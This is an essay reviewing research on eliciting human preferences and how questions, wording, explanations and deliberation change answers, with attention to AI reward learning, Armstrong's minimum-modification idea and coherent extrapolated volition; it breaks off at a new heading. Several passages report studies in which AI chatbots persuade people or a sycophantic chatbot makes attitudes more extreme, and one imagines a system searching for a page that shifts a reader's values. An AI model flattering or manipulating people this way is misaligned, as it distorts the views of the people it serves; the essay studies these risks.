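The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one model or the other. In one experiment, with 39 to 43 people in each group, they displayed the relevant quantity beside each path without telling anyone to use it. In another, they taught ten people per group to calculate the quantity and choose by it, with practice and corrections. They then repeated the training with new participants, who applied the rule in a different game, about a spaceship. In the last experiment, with nine people per group, they changed only the wording of the question. The control group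 read "Which path do you prefer?", while the others read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The share of choices that agreed with each model was as follows.

| What the researchers changed | Preference model | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
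| Trained people | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained people, then switched games | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing a number on the screen changed about a quarter of the choices in the partial return group, although nobody had asked participants to pay attention to it. Rewording the question had a smaller effect, and only for partial return. In another version, with random teleporting tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about where the van would end up. The question moved choices significantly towards the regret model, which was not the intended model. Rewording a question to remove one influence could therefore introduce another.

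These figures are less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. The statistical tests counted individual choices, but each person in the smaller experiments made about fifty of them, so a few unusual people could affect hundreds of data points. The researchers also excluded people who failed a test of whether they understood the game. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Exclusions this uneven can make randomly assigned groups no longer comparable.

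The training experiment also changed two things at once. When choosing, people trained in partial return were asked which path had the highest score so far, instead of "Which path do you prefer?" The new question has a correct answer, and someone can give it while preferring the other path. The participants' reports suggest this happened. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), the partial return group averaged 4.2 and the regret group 6.3.

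### Whether only the expression changed

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their methods change how people use their reward function to make choices, but not the function itself. If so, a designer could freely shape how respondents choose without changing what they want. The low agreement in the partial return group gives their argument some support, because people seem to have followed the rule without coming to agree with it.

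However, the experiments couldn't have detected a change in what people want. In all of them, the researchers taught participants a reward function before collecting any choices, and participants had to judge paths by its points rather than by their own preferences. The researchers checked whether people understood the points, and considered whether the influenced groups had simply learned them better. They expected any such effect to be small, because in the main experiments no single group's choices fitted both models best. In the training experiment, though, the choices of the group trained in regret fitted both models better than the control group's did, so better learning may have played some part. To find out whether training changes people's own preferences, researchers would have to ask about things people already care about before training, then ask again later without the training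 wording.

Until somebody does that, I expect the answer to depend on the subject. A person who spends an afternoon picking the van with the higher score so far probably won't start spending their savings. Someone who spends months rating an AI assistant's replies by a rule about politeness might well find blunt people more irritating afterward. The experiments give no evidence either way.

There is still a good case for shaping respondents. Any wording may influence the answer, and the researchers said only that they chose their control question to reduce influence. If the algorithm misinterprets people's choices, an AI system may also pursue goals that nobody has. In most of the experiments, reward functions learned from influenced choices led to near-optimal play more often than those from the control group. Training in partial return within the same game was an exception and produced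 worse reward functions than the control. In the version with random tunnels, the question meant to encourage regret gave mixed results, helping only when the algorithm had more choices to learn from.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest deliberately collecting answers under more than one preference model. An algorithm can learn from partial-return answers that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and from regret answers that buying the ticket was a mistake. An elicitor who asks both questions, and records which one each answer addresses, learns something that neither would reveal alone. Armstrong wanted something similar from his many wordings of one question. It is misleading, however, to train everyone to answer one of the questions and then report the result simply as what people prefer.

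By Armstrong's definition, the training changes the reaction, because these participants learned to build a particular model and judge by a particular variable. An elicitor who wants to shape respondents but keep the change small could start from how they already choose. Without training, 68.8% of choices agreed with the regret model and 53.7% with partial return. Training towards either model raised agreement with it to about 75%, an increase of less than 7 percentage points for regret and almost 22 for partial return, which people liked less.

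### What people do after answering

Asking people about a behaviour can change whether they carry it out, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. The effect is one form of measurement reactivity. *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)*, a plan for research to support guidance on medical trials, defines that term to include changes in feelings and beliefs as well. Decades earlier, researchers had shown that interviewing people about whether they intended to vote changed how likely they were to vote.

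Individual studies can make the effect look large. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a study in which researchers asked students whether they intended to exercise, and the share who reported exercising two months later rose from 14% to 26%. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* cites another in which questions about drinking reduced alcohol consumption by 18% a year later.

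Across 116 tests with about 55,000 people, Wood and colleagues found that asking had an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. This would move the average person from the 50th to about the 59th percentile of the unasked group. Small studies with large effects were over-represented, as happens when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. Adjusting for this lowered the estimate to 0.15.

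Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, found a still smaller average effect of 0.06, enough to move someone to about the 52nd percentile. They combined 43 comparisons covering about 104,000 people, all from randomised trials with health-related outcomes. The effect was 0.09 in the 37 studies whose researchers hadn't registered a plan in advance, and -0.02 in the six whose researchers had, with a confidence interval from -0.07 to 0.04. Registration makes it harder to hide a null result or to pick whichever outcome worked, so this difference is serious evidence against the effect. Miles and colleagues acknowledge that publication bias might account for all of the effect, but still conclude that it is probably real, though small and inconsistent.

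I'm inclined to agree with them, partly because of what the registered trials asked. Two of these trials, on bowel cancer screening and organ donation, contributed about three-quarters of the people in that group, and both asked about anticipated regret, such as how bad someone would feel if they didn't go for screening. In the review by Wood and colleagues, studies with such questions had an average effect of only 0.08, against 0.26 for the rest, possibly because people noticed the pressure and resisted it. The null result may therefore hold for pointed questions in official letters but not for all questions. Field trials also tend to count everyone who received the questionnaire, including those who threw it away, which dilutes any effect on people who answered. But Wood and colleagues found no link between response rates and effect sizes, so dilution can't explain much.

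Some researchers have hoped to use questions to improve public health. In a 2016 commentary, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta compared Wood's review with an earlier one of their own and thought the case for doing this was limited. All three also worked with Miles and colleagues on the 2020 update of that earlier review, which was done out of concern that measurement could bias health trials. An elicitor has a similar concern and would prefer that asking had no effect. But an average effect near zero could hide changes in opposite directions. One explanation of the effect is that a question brings an existing attitude to mind, so people act on it more. If so, people who like exercise would do more of it after being asked and people who dislike it would do less, which could leave the average unchanged. Some of the studies that Wood and colleagues describe did find that questions made people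 with negative attitudes less likely to act.

If this explanation is right, the questions altered behaviour by strengthening preferences people already had, which is a milder modification than giving them new ones. But the evidence for the explanation is thin. Wood and colleagues built an indirect index of how accessible people's attitudes were, and it predicted effect sizes but explained less than 0.1% of the variation between studies. Their tests did not support the main rival explanation, that people act to avoid the discomfort of contradicting their own predictions.

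When studies rely on self-reports, asking about a behaviour might change only what people say they did. In *The effect of mere-measurement of cognitions on physical activity behavior*, a randomised trial with overweight and obese adults, people who had filled in a questionnaire about exercise reported 0.20 standard deviations more exercise three months later. They may have exercised more, or they may have learned from the questionnaire what answers the researchers wanted. Across studies, changes in reporting don't seem to explain the whole effect, because Miles and colleagues found an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations whether researchers used self-reports or objective measures such as attendance records.

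Wood and colleagues' findings give an elicitor some idea of where to be careful. Effects were larger in students than in other people, and for easy and socially approved behaviours than for difficult or disapproved ones. They shrank as the delay between question and behaviour grew. Asking people to predict what they would do had an average effect of 0.29, while asking what they intended to do had an average effect of 0.12. That difference would be a poor reason to rewrite a questionnaire, because it wasn't among those that remained when Wood and colleagues analysed several features together.

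Much of this research concerns changes the experimenters hoped to see. *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes*, a review of questionnaires in which patients describe their own health, notes that the studies it covers didn't look for harm. A patient who answers twenty questions about pain every month may start to notice pain more, and trials that count gym visits wouldn't detect this.

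### Answering questions and then checking less

AI assistants increasingly ask users what they want before recommending something, and this can affect how carefully people read the recommendation. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half received recommendations without any questions. Each person made three decisions, for which one recommendation was sound and two broke a stated requirement.

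For the smart lock, the instructions might require that the lock be installed within a week. The assistant asked whether users would rather install it themselves or have someone else do it. The flawed version of the reply recommended a lock that suited the user's choice but would take two weeks to arrive. The instructions stayed on the screen, so the user could spot the error by comparing the reply with them.

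People who had answered questions spent an average of 55.0 seconds reading the reply, compared with 80.7 for people who hadn't. They accepted 60% of all replies unchanged, compared with 46% in the other group. For replies with a planted error, the figures were 52% and 39%. They named the error in 30% of those replies, compared with 38% in the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They felt that the assistant understood them better and saw less need to double-check it, but they didn't report trusting it more in general.

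People who answered questions were more likely to miss errors in the parts that the questions had covered. They accepted 60% of replies with an error in one of those parts, but only 43% of replies with an error elsewhere. They named 23% of the errors in the parts they had discussed and 37% of the others. People seem to treat a part as settled once they have told the assistant what they want, such as how to install a lock.

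Not all of this comes from the questions. The group that answered them got replies that followed their stated wishes, while the other group got options picked at random. People therefore had good reason to accept more of the tailored replies. Acceptance of sound replies also rose, from 61% to 76%, and requests for changes on grounds of taste fell from 19% to 11%. Zheng and colleagues accept that their design can't separate the effect of answering questions from the effect of getting a better-fitting reply. Assistants that ask questions normally also tailor their replies to the answers, so the figures are still a fair guide to what happens in use.

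The result matters for elicitation because many companies treat a user's response to a recommendation as evidence of what the user wants. If an assistant asks two questions and the user then accepts its reply without reading it closely, the company may record approval of a lock that arrives a week too late. The questions have improved the data on how the user wants the lock installed but made the data collected afterward less reliable. This is a practical reason for Armstrong's rule that only the first intervention in a window counts.

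### Choices and reasons that leave a trace

Comparisons are a popular way to elicit preferences, since people find it easier to pick one of two things than to put a number on either. Psychologists have long suspected that choosing changes the preference. In the standard experiment, someone rates a set of items, chooses between two that they rated about equally, and then rates everything again. The rating of the chosen item usually goes up, and the rating of the rejected one goes down.

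In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Keith Chen and Jane Risen argued that this pattern would appear even if choosing didn't change people's preferences. Suppose a woman's real liking for two posters is 7 and 5, but she first rates both 6. Offered a choice, she takes the one she really likes more. Her second ratings happen to be accurate, at 7 and 5. Because the gap grew from 0 to 2, an experimenter would conclude that choosing had changed her mind, but her choice only showed which first rating was too low. To test the argument, Chen and Risen had people make both sets of ratings before choosing, and the gap still grew even though the choice couldn't have affected the ratings.

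In *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies that avoided this artefact and found an average change of about 0.4 standard deviations. Choosing does seem to alter preferences, though less than the older experiments implied. Most of the choices in these studies are between items that people like about equally. An efficient elicitor would ask about the same kind of comparison, because the answers are hardest to predict.

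Experiments on choice blindness go further by making people believe they gave an answer they never gave. Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked people for their views on political issues and secretly moved some of the answers to the opposite side. Participants then reviewed their answers, and one group also explained them. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their views had moved towards the false answers, and much further among those who had given reasons. The first experiment had 140 participants, and a second with 232 produced the same results.

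This is the best evidence I know of for Avturchin's worry about the Neanderthals. A person can end up holding an opinion because they once had to defend it, even if it was never theirs. An AI system that summarises a conversation incorrectly is in effect falsifying the person's answers by accident. If it then asks the user to say more about why they feel that way, it repeats the condition in which attitudes changed most. Someone who needs to ask for reasons should at least let people see their original words, and should ask only after recording every answer that giving reasons might affect.

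Armstrong's suggested window is also a week long. An altered answer from Monday could still affect what someone says the following Monday, so leaving a week between questions wouldn't guarantee a fresh reaction.

### Whether longer conversations make preferences more extreme

Research on ordinary questionnaires gives little support to Armstrong's warning that longer interaction can create more extreme preferences. Wood and colleagues found no significant relation between the number of questions and the size of the effect on behaviour, but most of their studies asked only one question about intentions or predictions, so the number varied little. In one trial reviewed by Miles and colleagues, researchers interviewed young women every week for a year about pregnancy and contraception. On average, that trial and the three other studies of sexual behaviour in the review showed no clear effect.

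Conversations with AI systems are a harder test because the system can respond to what the person says. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain and told the systems to argue for particular political positions. A conversation changed people's views 41% to 52% more than a written message of about 200 words, depending on the model. Participants had to exchange only two messages but averaged seven, over about nine minutes. Roughly 36% to 42% of the change remained a month later.

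This fits Armstrong's warning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the conversation's length. A nine-minute exchange also contains more facts and arguments than a 200-word message and can answer objections, and any of these could explain the difference. Comparing people who talked for longer with people who stopped early wouldn't isolate it either, because those who kept talking may have been more open to persuasion from the start.

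*Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI* (Argyle et al., 2025) found that conversation added much less to persuasion. Its AI-written arguments changed people's views, but exchanges designed to make people think harder about the subject changed them only slightly more than a single generic message did. The two results needn't conflict, since the systems and instructions differed. They suggest that a time limit alone is weak protection, because a short message from a good persuader may cause most of the change in a person's views.

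Neither study shows that people became more extreme. Argyle and colleagues had their systems argue against what participants already believed, so successful persuasion made some of them more moderate. Whether a conversation makes someone more extreme or more moderate depends largely on which side the system takes. *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) tested this directly in three experiments with 3,285 people. Short political conversations with a chatbot that agreed with people made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. People also tended to see the agreeable chatbot as unbiased.

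The agreeable chatbot is the more worrying one for an elicitor because its influence may be hard to notice. People would probably say that an interviewer who agreed with them, supplied supporting facts and never objected had barely influenced them. In these experiments, however, the one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while the validation mostly made the conversation more enjoyable. An AI interviewer can therefore be friendly without doing much harm, provided that it doesn't help people argue for the answers they have just given.

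## Choosing how much to tell the person before asking

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people in a village would accept wind turbines on the ridge above it. The short question "Would you mind turbines on the ridge?" leaves little room for persuasion. But one villager pictures two turbines and another pictures forty. A third can't say because she doesn't know whether she would hear them from her garden, and a fourth has never thought about the ridge. The researcher could state the number of turbines, play a recording and give everyone a week to think. This might help the villagers answer, but it would also let the researcher influence them, if only by choosing between a recording from a calm day and one from a gale.

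How much to tell a person before asking depends on what would be wrong with their answer otherwise. A few extra words can clear up a misunderstanding. Supplying facts takes longer, and someone has to choose which ones to include. If the person has no settled view, more time may help them form one, but researchers then have to decide whether that new view is what they set out to measure.

### The best length for a question

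A made-up model shows how misunderstanding and influence pull against each other. Nobody has measured its quantities, and the numbers are only for illustration. Let $L$ be the length of the question, including any explanation. Compare the answer with what the person would say if they understood perfectly and nobody had influenced them, and let the expected squared error be

$$E(L) = \frac{s}{L} + (bL)^2$$

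Here $s$ is the noise from misunderstanding, which matters less as the explanation gets longer, and $b$ is the influence per unit of length. Influence pushes the answer in one direction, so it acts as a bias, and its square adds to the error.

The error is smallest where $L^3 = s/(2b^2)$. For $s = 16$ and $b = 1$, the best length is 2, where misunderstanding contributes 8 and influence 4, for a total of 12. A question half as long gives an error of 17, and one twice as long gives 20. If the asker explains things more neutrally, so that $b = 1/8$, the best length rises to 8 and the error falls to 3. At the best length, misunderstanding always contributes twice as much as influence. So under this model, an elicitor who shortens the question until almost no influence remains has made it too short.

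Averaging several answers also reduces noise. With eight independent answers and $b = 1$, the noise term falls to an eighth of its size, the best question length is 1, and the error is again 3. Averaging doesn't remove the question's influence, which shifts all eight answers in the same direction, but the lower noise makes it possible to ask a shorter question.

Eight answers from one person are rarely independent. A villager who pictured forty turbines the first time will probably picture them again. If the correlation between any two of her errors is 1/2, averaging eight answers leaves 9/16 of the noise instead of 1/8. By the eighth question, she has also heard eight times as much from the asker. If the asker's influence grows in proportion to everything she has heard, the average answer carries 4.5 times the influence of the first. With both effects in the model, the lowest possible error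 is about 22, so the researcher would do better to ask once.

Asking eight different villagers avoids both effects, but it estimates their average opinion, which may not be what any of them wants. One person could give eight independent answers only across the separate versions of the week that Armstrong imagined.

### A night to think, or ten seconds

Economists who value public goods often ask people what they would pay for something that isn't on sale. In *Giving Respondents Time to Think in Contingent Valuation Studies*, Whittington, Smith and colleagues (1992) asked households in Nigeria to bid for public taps and private connections to an improved water system. Some people bid in a single interview, while others heard the description and bid after a day to think. Those with more time bid less for both. In *Reliability of Stated Preferences for Cholera and Typhoid Vaccines with Time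 to Think in Hue, Vietnam*, Cook, Whittington and colleagues (2007) found that people given a night to think about buying the vaccines were also willing to pay less, and that fewer of their choices broke basic rules of consistency.

Neither experiment shows whether the second answers were closer to the truth, because neither compared the bids with what people paid when the taps or vaccines went on sale. People who are pleased by the idea of clean water may only later remember the school fees, in which case their lower bids would be more accurate. But people can also become consistent by adopting a crude rule, such as refusing anything above a certain price.

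A night's delay also lets people talk to their families, but they would normally make such a decision with their families anyway, and the asker has told them nothing more. If the elicitor is mainly worried about the asker's influence, giving people time is therefore safer than giving them an explanation, at least for decisions they would ordinarily sleep on.

The opposite approach is to hurry people, hoping they will reveal what they want before they have time to calculate. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012), David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak used a game in which four players choose how much money to put into a common pot. The experimenters double the pot and divide it equally, so the group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns the most by contributing nothing. People who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than people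 who had to wait at least that long. If the result were reliable, it would suggest that first reactions are more generous than considered ones.

Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) repeated one of these experiments in 21 laboratories for *Registered Replication Report*. When they counted everyone assigned to each group, people told to hurry contributed 0.37 percentage points less than the others, whereas in the original data they contributed 8.6 points more. The earlier result depended heavily on whom the researchers counted. In the replication, 65.9% of the people told to hurry missed the deadline, but only 7.5% of the others answered too soon. After the replicators dropped all of these people, as in the original analysis, the hurried group contributed 10.37 points more. But this compared roughly the quickest third of one group with nearly all of the other, and people who decide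 quickly may be more cooperative to begin with.

*The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020) combined 82 experiments on 29,315 people and found a small overall effect of intuition on cooperation. The effect was no longer detectable without the six experiments that told people to rely on emotion instead of reason. A one- or two-sentence instruction seems to have affected cooperation more than deadlines did.

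So there is little reason to think that a deadline shows what people are really like, at least when it comes to cooperation. The large number of late answers suggests that a deadline does make it harder to read the instructions. Armstrong asked for an unvarnished initial reaction to keep the asker's influence out, and an elicitor can do that while letting people take as long as they like to understand the question.

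### When reasons make a choice worse

Asking people to analyze their reasons before they answer can make their answers less useful. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters for *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Before rating the jams, one group wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while a control group wrote about something unrelated. The control group's ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for the group that gave reasons.

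Wilson and Schooler's explanation was that people don't fully know why they like things. When asked for reasons, they name features that are easy to put into words, such as a lumpy texture, and then adjust their ratings to match. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons before choosing psychology courses were less likely to pick the ones that earlier students had rated highly.

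Agreement with experts is an odd standard for what a particular student likes, since the student may reasonably prefer the jam that experts ranked 44th. A follow-up by Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, is more relevant because it used people's own later satisfaction as the standard, though that is imperfect too. Participants chose a poster to take home, and when the experimenters phoned a few weeks later, those who had analysed their reasons before choosing were less satisfied with their poster.

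These experiments concern giving reasons, which is different from having more time, and they deal with matters of taste. *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?* (McMackin and Slovic, 2000) found that giving reasons harmed judgements of how much people would like advertisements but improved estimates of facts, such as the length of the Amazon. The villagers' question involves both taste and fact. Careful thought may help someone work out how loud a turbine will be from a kilometre away but make her a worse judge of whether she finds turbines ugly. A researcher who wants both answers could give her time to think about the noise but record her view of the turbines' appearance before asking her to explain it.

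### Facts and discussion

The political scientist James Fishkin designed deliberative polls, the most ambitious attempts to give people information. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, then invite them to spend a weekend reading balanced briefing papers, talking in small groups with a moderator, and questioning experts. Participants then answer the same questions again.

The changes can be large. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) describes a British poll on crime that brought 301 people to Manchester for a weekend in 1994. Over the weekend, the share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to reduce crime fell from 57% to 38%. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on 523 American voters who met near Dallas in 2019 and a control group of 844. Among the Republicans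 who attended, the share who thought that undocumented immigrants should have to return home before applying to enter the country legally fell from 79% to 40% by the end of the meeting.

Supporters of deliberative polls say the second set of answers shows what the public would think if it had a proper chance to consider the subject. This is a serious argument for a one-sentence survey question about prisons, because many people have no reason to look up reoffending rates, and their quick answer may depend on a false belief they would gladly give up. But a weekend of deliberation changes many things at once, including who people are with, which facts they hear and whether they feel they ought to be reasonable.

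A few experiments have tried to separate these influences. In a deliberative poll around New Haven, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010, *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*) randomly varied which of two local issues people discussed first, and asked for their opinions between the two discussions. They found that discussion substantially changed opinions about towns sharing tax revenue but not about expanding the airport. The airport was the more familiar controversy, so people probably had firmer views on it. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003, *When Does Deliberation Begin?*) followed an Australian citizens' jury considering a road through a rainforest. The jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during debate, although a jury of twelve is too small to establish a general rule.

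Who takes part in a discussion also affects the views people reach. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups with others from their own city. Afterwards, the liberal groups were more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, even in answers that people gave privately. A participant from Boulder might have reached quite different views in a mixed group with a moderator and a briefing paper. Either set of views would be her considered opinion, and the organiser would have strongly influenced which one she reached.

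The New Haven result suggests that a long explanation may add little if people already have firm views, so a short question will probably do. An explanation matters most to people without firm views, but it can also influence them most.

### What length fails to measure

In the made-up model, influence is proportional to length, which is easy to measure but only a proxy. *Experiments in Wording Questions* (Rugg, 1941) compared two questions, differing by one word, about public speeches against democracy. When asked whether the United States should allow such speeches, 62% of respondents said no. When asked whether it should forbid them, only 46% said yes, though both answers support the same policy.

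Some other wording choices have larger effects. In *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, Kenneth Rasinski (1989) analysed American surveys from the mid-1980s. Between 20% and 25% of people said that the country spent too little on "welfare", but 63% to 65% said so when the wording was "assistance to the poor". This gap of about 40 points is roughly as large as the change in Republicans' opinions after a long weekend of briefings and discussion near Dallas. The comparison is rough, because "welfare" may bring particular programmes to mind and because the wording probably changed people's answers more than their convictions. Still, a neutral paragraph about spending on the poor could easily affect answers less than the single word "welfare" does.

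The asker's choice of words is a separate source of influence. Choosing one of 1,024 short phrasings is a 10-bit choice, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, equivalent to ten yes-or-no decisions such as whether to use a warmer adjective or mention the cost first. Suppose the effects of the phrasings are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of one point on some scale. Picking at random has an expected effect of zero, but an asker who knows the effects and picks the most favourable phrasing can expect to move the answer by about 3.2 points. On the scale of the earlier model, that adds more than 10 to the squared error, even though all the phrasings are equally short.

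With only two phrasings to choose from, the expected shift falls to about 0.6 points. Limiting the choice therefore helps, but the number of bits doesn't measure how strong each phrasing is. A one-bit choice between two sentences can still cause a large shift if one of them is very persuasive. Conversely, a long page may not be tailored to anyone's weaknesses if a researcher reads the same page to every villager and has no stake in their answers.

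Choosing how much to tell the person matters more as the asker gets better at predicting people. Few of the pages people ordinarily write change a reader's values within an hour, but a system with even a moderately good model of one reader could search through many pages for the one that affects her most. That page might be no longer than an ordinary one and look no stranger. An elicitor should therefore consider how many versions the system could choose from and what it knew about the person when it chose, as well as how many words it used.

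### The case for reflected judgement

All this assumes that the person's early reaction is the right thing to protect. Many philosophers would instead give priority to the judgements people reach after reflection. John Rawls, who made reflective equilibrium a standard method in ethics with *A Theory of Justice* (1971), didn't accept first reactions even as a starting point. He set aside judgements that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. In his method, a person then adjusts the remaining judgements and the principles that might explain them, each in light of the other, until they fit. On this view, someone who abandons a first reaction after careful thought has found a mistake, and an elicitor who records the first reaction and acts on it preserves that mistake.

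*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. Anyone who knows this and hands him box A has respected his answer without helping him, because he wanted the diamond. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a harder case, in which Fred decides to murder a man called Steve. Fred says he is protecting others, but he is acting out of hatred, and he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had wanted. Fred's immediate reaction is to favour the murder, but it is hard to believe that a helper who understood him would count that as what he wants.

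The argument is stronger when the results will last. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* imagines people defining a value such as liberal democracy for an AI system, though they would predictably want to adjust the definition after more discussion. It asks whether they would want to be stuck with their off-the-cuff version a million years later. Forethought, a research organisation, makes a related argument about AI systems that take over important decisions: a world that locks in roughly current values probably misses almost all the value it could have had. Armstrong wanted a utility function because it would be stable, so he can't dismiss this worry by saying that people may revise their answers later.

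Paul Christiano made the idea more precise. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses it as a utility function over possible worlds, where the utility of a world $w$ is

$$U(w) = \text{how good I would judge } w \text{ to be, after an idealised process of reflection}$$

This is a form of *indirect normativity*, which specifies an AI system's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Christiano (2012) worked out one version in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes it, designers make a mathematical model of one human brain and specify an environment in which it spends centuries thinking about what is good. $U$ is the utility function the brain settles on. Nobody can run this calculation, so an AI system would have to estimate $U$. The definition can still be exact, just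 as the number of primes below some enormous limit is exact even if nobody can count them. Christiano didn't think the proposal adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences.

A system can work out what a better-informed Fred would say without changing the real Fred. Armstrong's first reactions are mostly hypothetical too, so the two approaches may leave the actual person equally undisturbed. They differ in which hypothetical version of the person they give authority to.

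### Armstrong's reply

Armstrong (2013) didn't trust even a later version of himself. *Mahatma Armstrong* describes how his values might develop through a series of imagined improvements. He starts out wanting to be more altruistic towards other people, and the person he becomes wants to include animals. The next sees no good reason to value humans above other sentient creatures. His successors find the boundary of sentience arbitrary, then the boundary of life, and end up valuing everything, including rocks. The seventh Armstrong is so distressed by the harm that valuable things do to one another that he decides to destroy all life and preserve what remains in stasis. This outcome would appall the first Armstrong, even though each version chose the next for reasons that seemed good at the time.

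One commenter on *Mahatma Armstrong* did not find it suspicious that many starting points lead to a few end points, since optimisation usually works that way. That is a fair point about convergence, but it gives the first Armstrong no reason to welcome where he ends up. Another commenter suggested simulating an argument between the first Armstrong and each later one, and accepting changes only as far as the first could be convinced. This would at least let the first Armstrong reject changes based on his starting values. But the seventh Armstrong may be a much better debater than the first, and minimum modification is supposed to prevent long arguments with a skilled persuader.

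Armstrong's broader concern was value drift, in which a person's values gradually change into ones they wouldn't originally have endorsed. He distinguished thinking that solves a particular problem from thinking that changes the thinker's values. It seemed fairly safe to him to ask ten simulated copies of himself to spend a week each on ten theorems and return proofs, but asking one copy to think about morality for ten thousand years and then doing whatever it said seemed to risk drift. He suggested judging the cases in between by the length of the thinking, the nature of the problem and how much information comes back. He also thought the word "simulation" made people less careful. Few would expect good results from locking safety researchers in an isolated house without internet for ten years, and a simulated environment could be far more alienating than a house.

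Defenders of reflection can answer that wiser versions of ourselves would notice the danger and guard against it. Armstrong called this an almost fully general counterargument, because defenders could leave any problem to the wiser selves. He had found problems in such schemes that others hadn't expected, and he worried that the idealised thinkers might find them too late, after their values had changed. His worry is a good reason to study the dangers beforehand, but not to prefer a first reaction on every subject. His critics also pointed out that ordinary life will change people's values too, especially as technology makes it stranger. Some people's present views about how to form their values are so poor that locking them in early could be a disaster.

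The case of Fred and Steve remains difficult for Armstrong. He would rely on Fred's other partial preferences, including his belief that hatred doesn't justify killing, to outweigh his wish to kill Steve. If Fred had no such belief, the synthesis would reproduce his malice, and Armstrong accepted that an evil person's utility function would be evil. Reflection offers more hope of improvement in that case, but centuries of thought could also make Fred's hatred more systematic.

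### How far to go beyond the first answer

Yudkowsky and Armstrong agree more about short extrapolations than long ones. Yudkowsky measures the distance of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain to the present person. The distance is short if the person would agree at once, as Fred would that he wants box B. It is medium if the conclusion would take years of education to appreciate, and long if the person couldn't understand it at all. Yudkowsky thought that people helping a friend shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because human predictions are unreliable and people are too fond of interfering in each other's lives. Coherent extrapolated volition goes much further, but he intended it for an AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* adds that designers should attempt this only if they are extremely confident that they can align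 an AI on complicated targets.

*One-step hypothetical preferences* also calls Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals "a minimum extrapolation". But a one-step question changes the situation without changing what the person knows, and Fred needs to learn where the diamond is in the situation he is already in. A person can react freshly to a new question and still be wrong about the facts.

Armstrong's synthesis corrects for factual errors after the person has answered. Suppose a man wants to date someone because he believes it would make him happy and respected. Armstrong would record the wishes to be happy and respected, and if the man is wrong about what the relationship would bring, the system would steer him away from it. An elicitor can use the same method to keep a question short. If Fred says what he wants the box for, the elicitor doesn't have to tell him anything, because it already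 knows where the diamond is. If the villager says she would mind turbines only if they kept her awake, the researcher can work out how loud they would be in her bedroom.

This works less well when the fact is about the experience itself. A villager who has never heard a turbine may not know whether the sound would bother her, and a decibel figure won't help her judge. She probably needs to hear a recording, which the researcher should choose by a rule fixed in advance, such as using one made at the average wind speed on the ridge. The researcher should still ask the plain question first and write down the reply, because the villager can't give an uninformed answer after hearing the recording. If the researcher has reason to think villagers will stick to their first reply to stay consistent, it is better to ask half of them before any explanation and the other half only afterwards, and to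 report the two results separately.

When a person's first answer differs from their considered one, Yudkowsky would let distant extrapolations of their views warn against an action much more easily than recommend one. If villagers say yes to the turbines but would predictably regret them once better informed, the researcher has a reason to pause. If they say no and would come to love the turbines only after a year of study, the researcher has much weaker grounds for building them.

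## Predicting the reaction instead of asking

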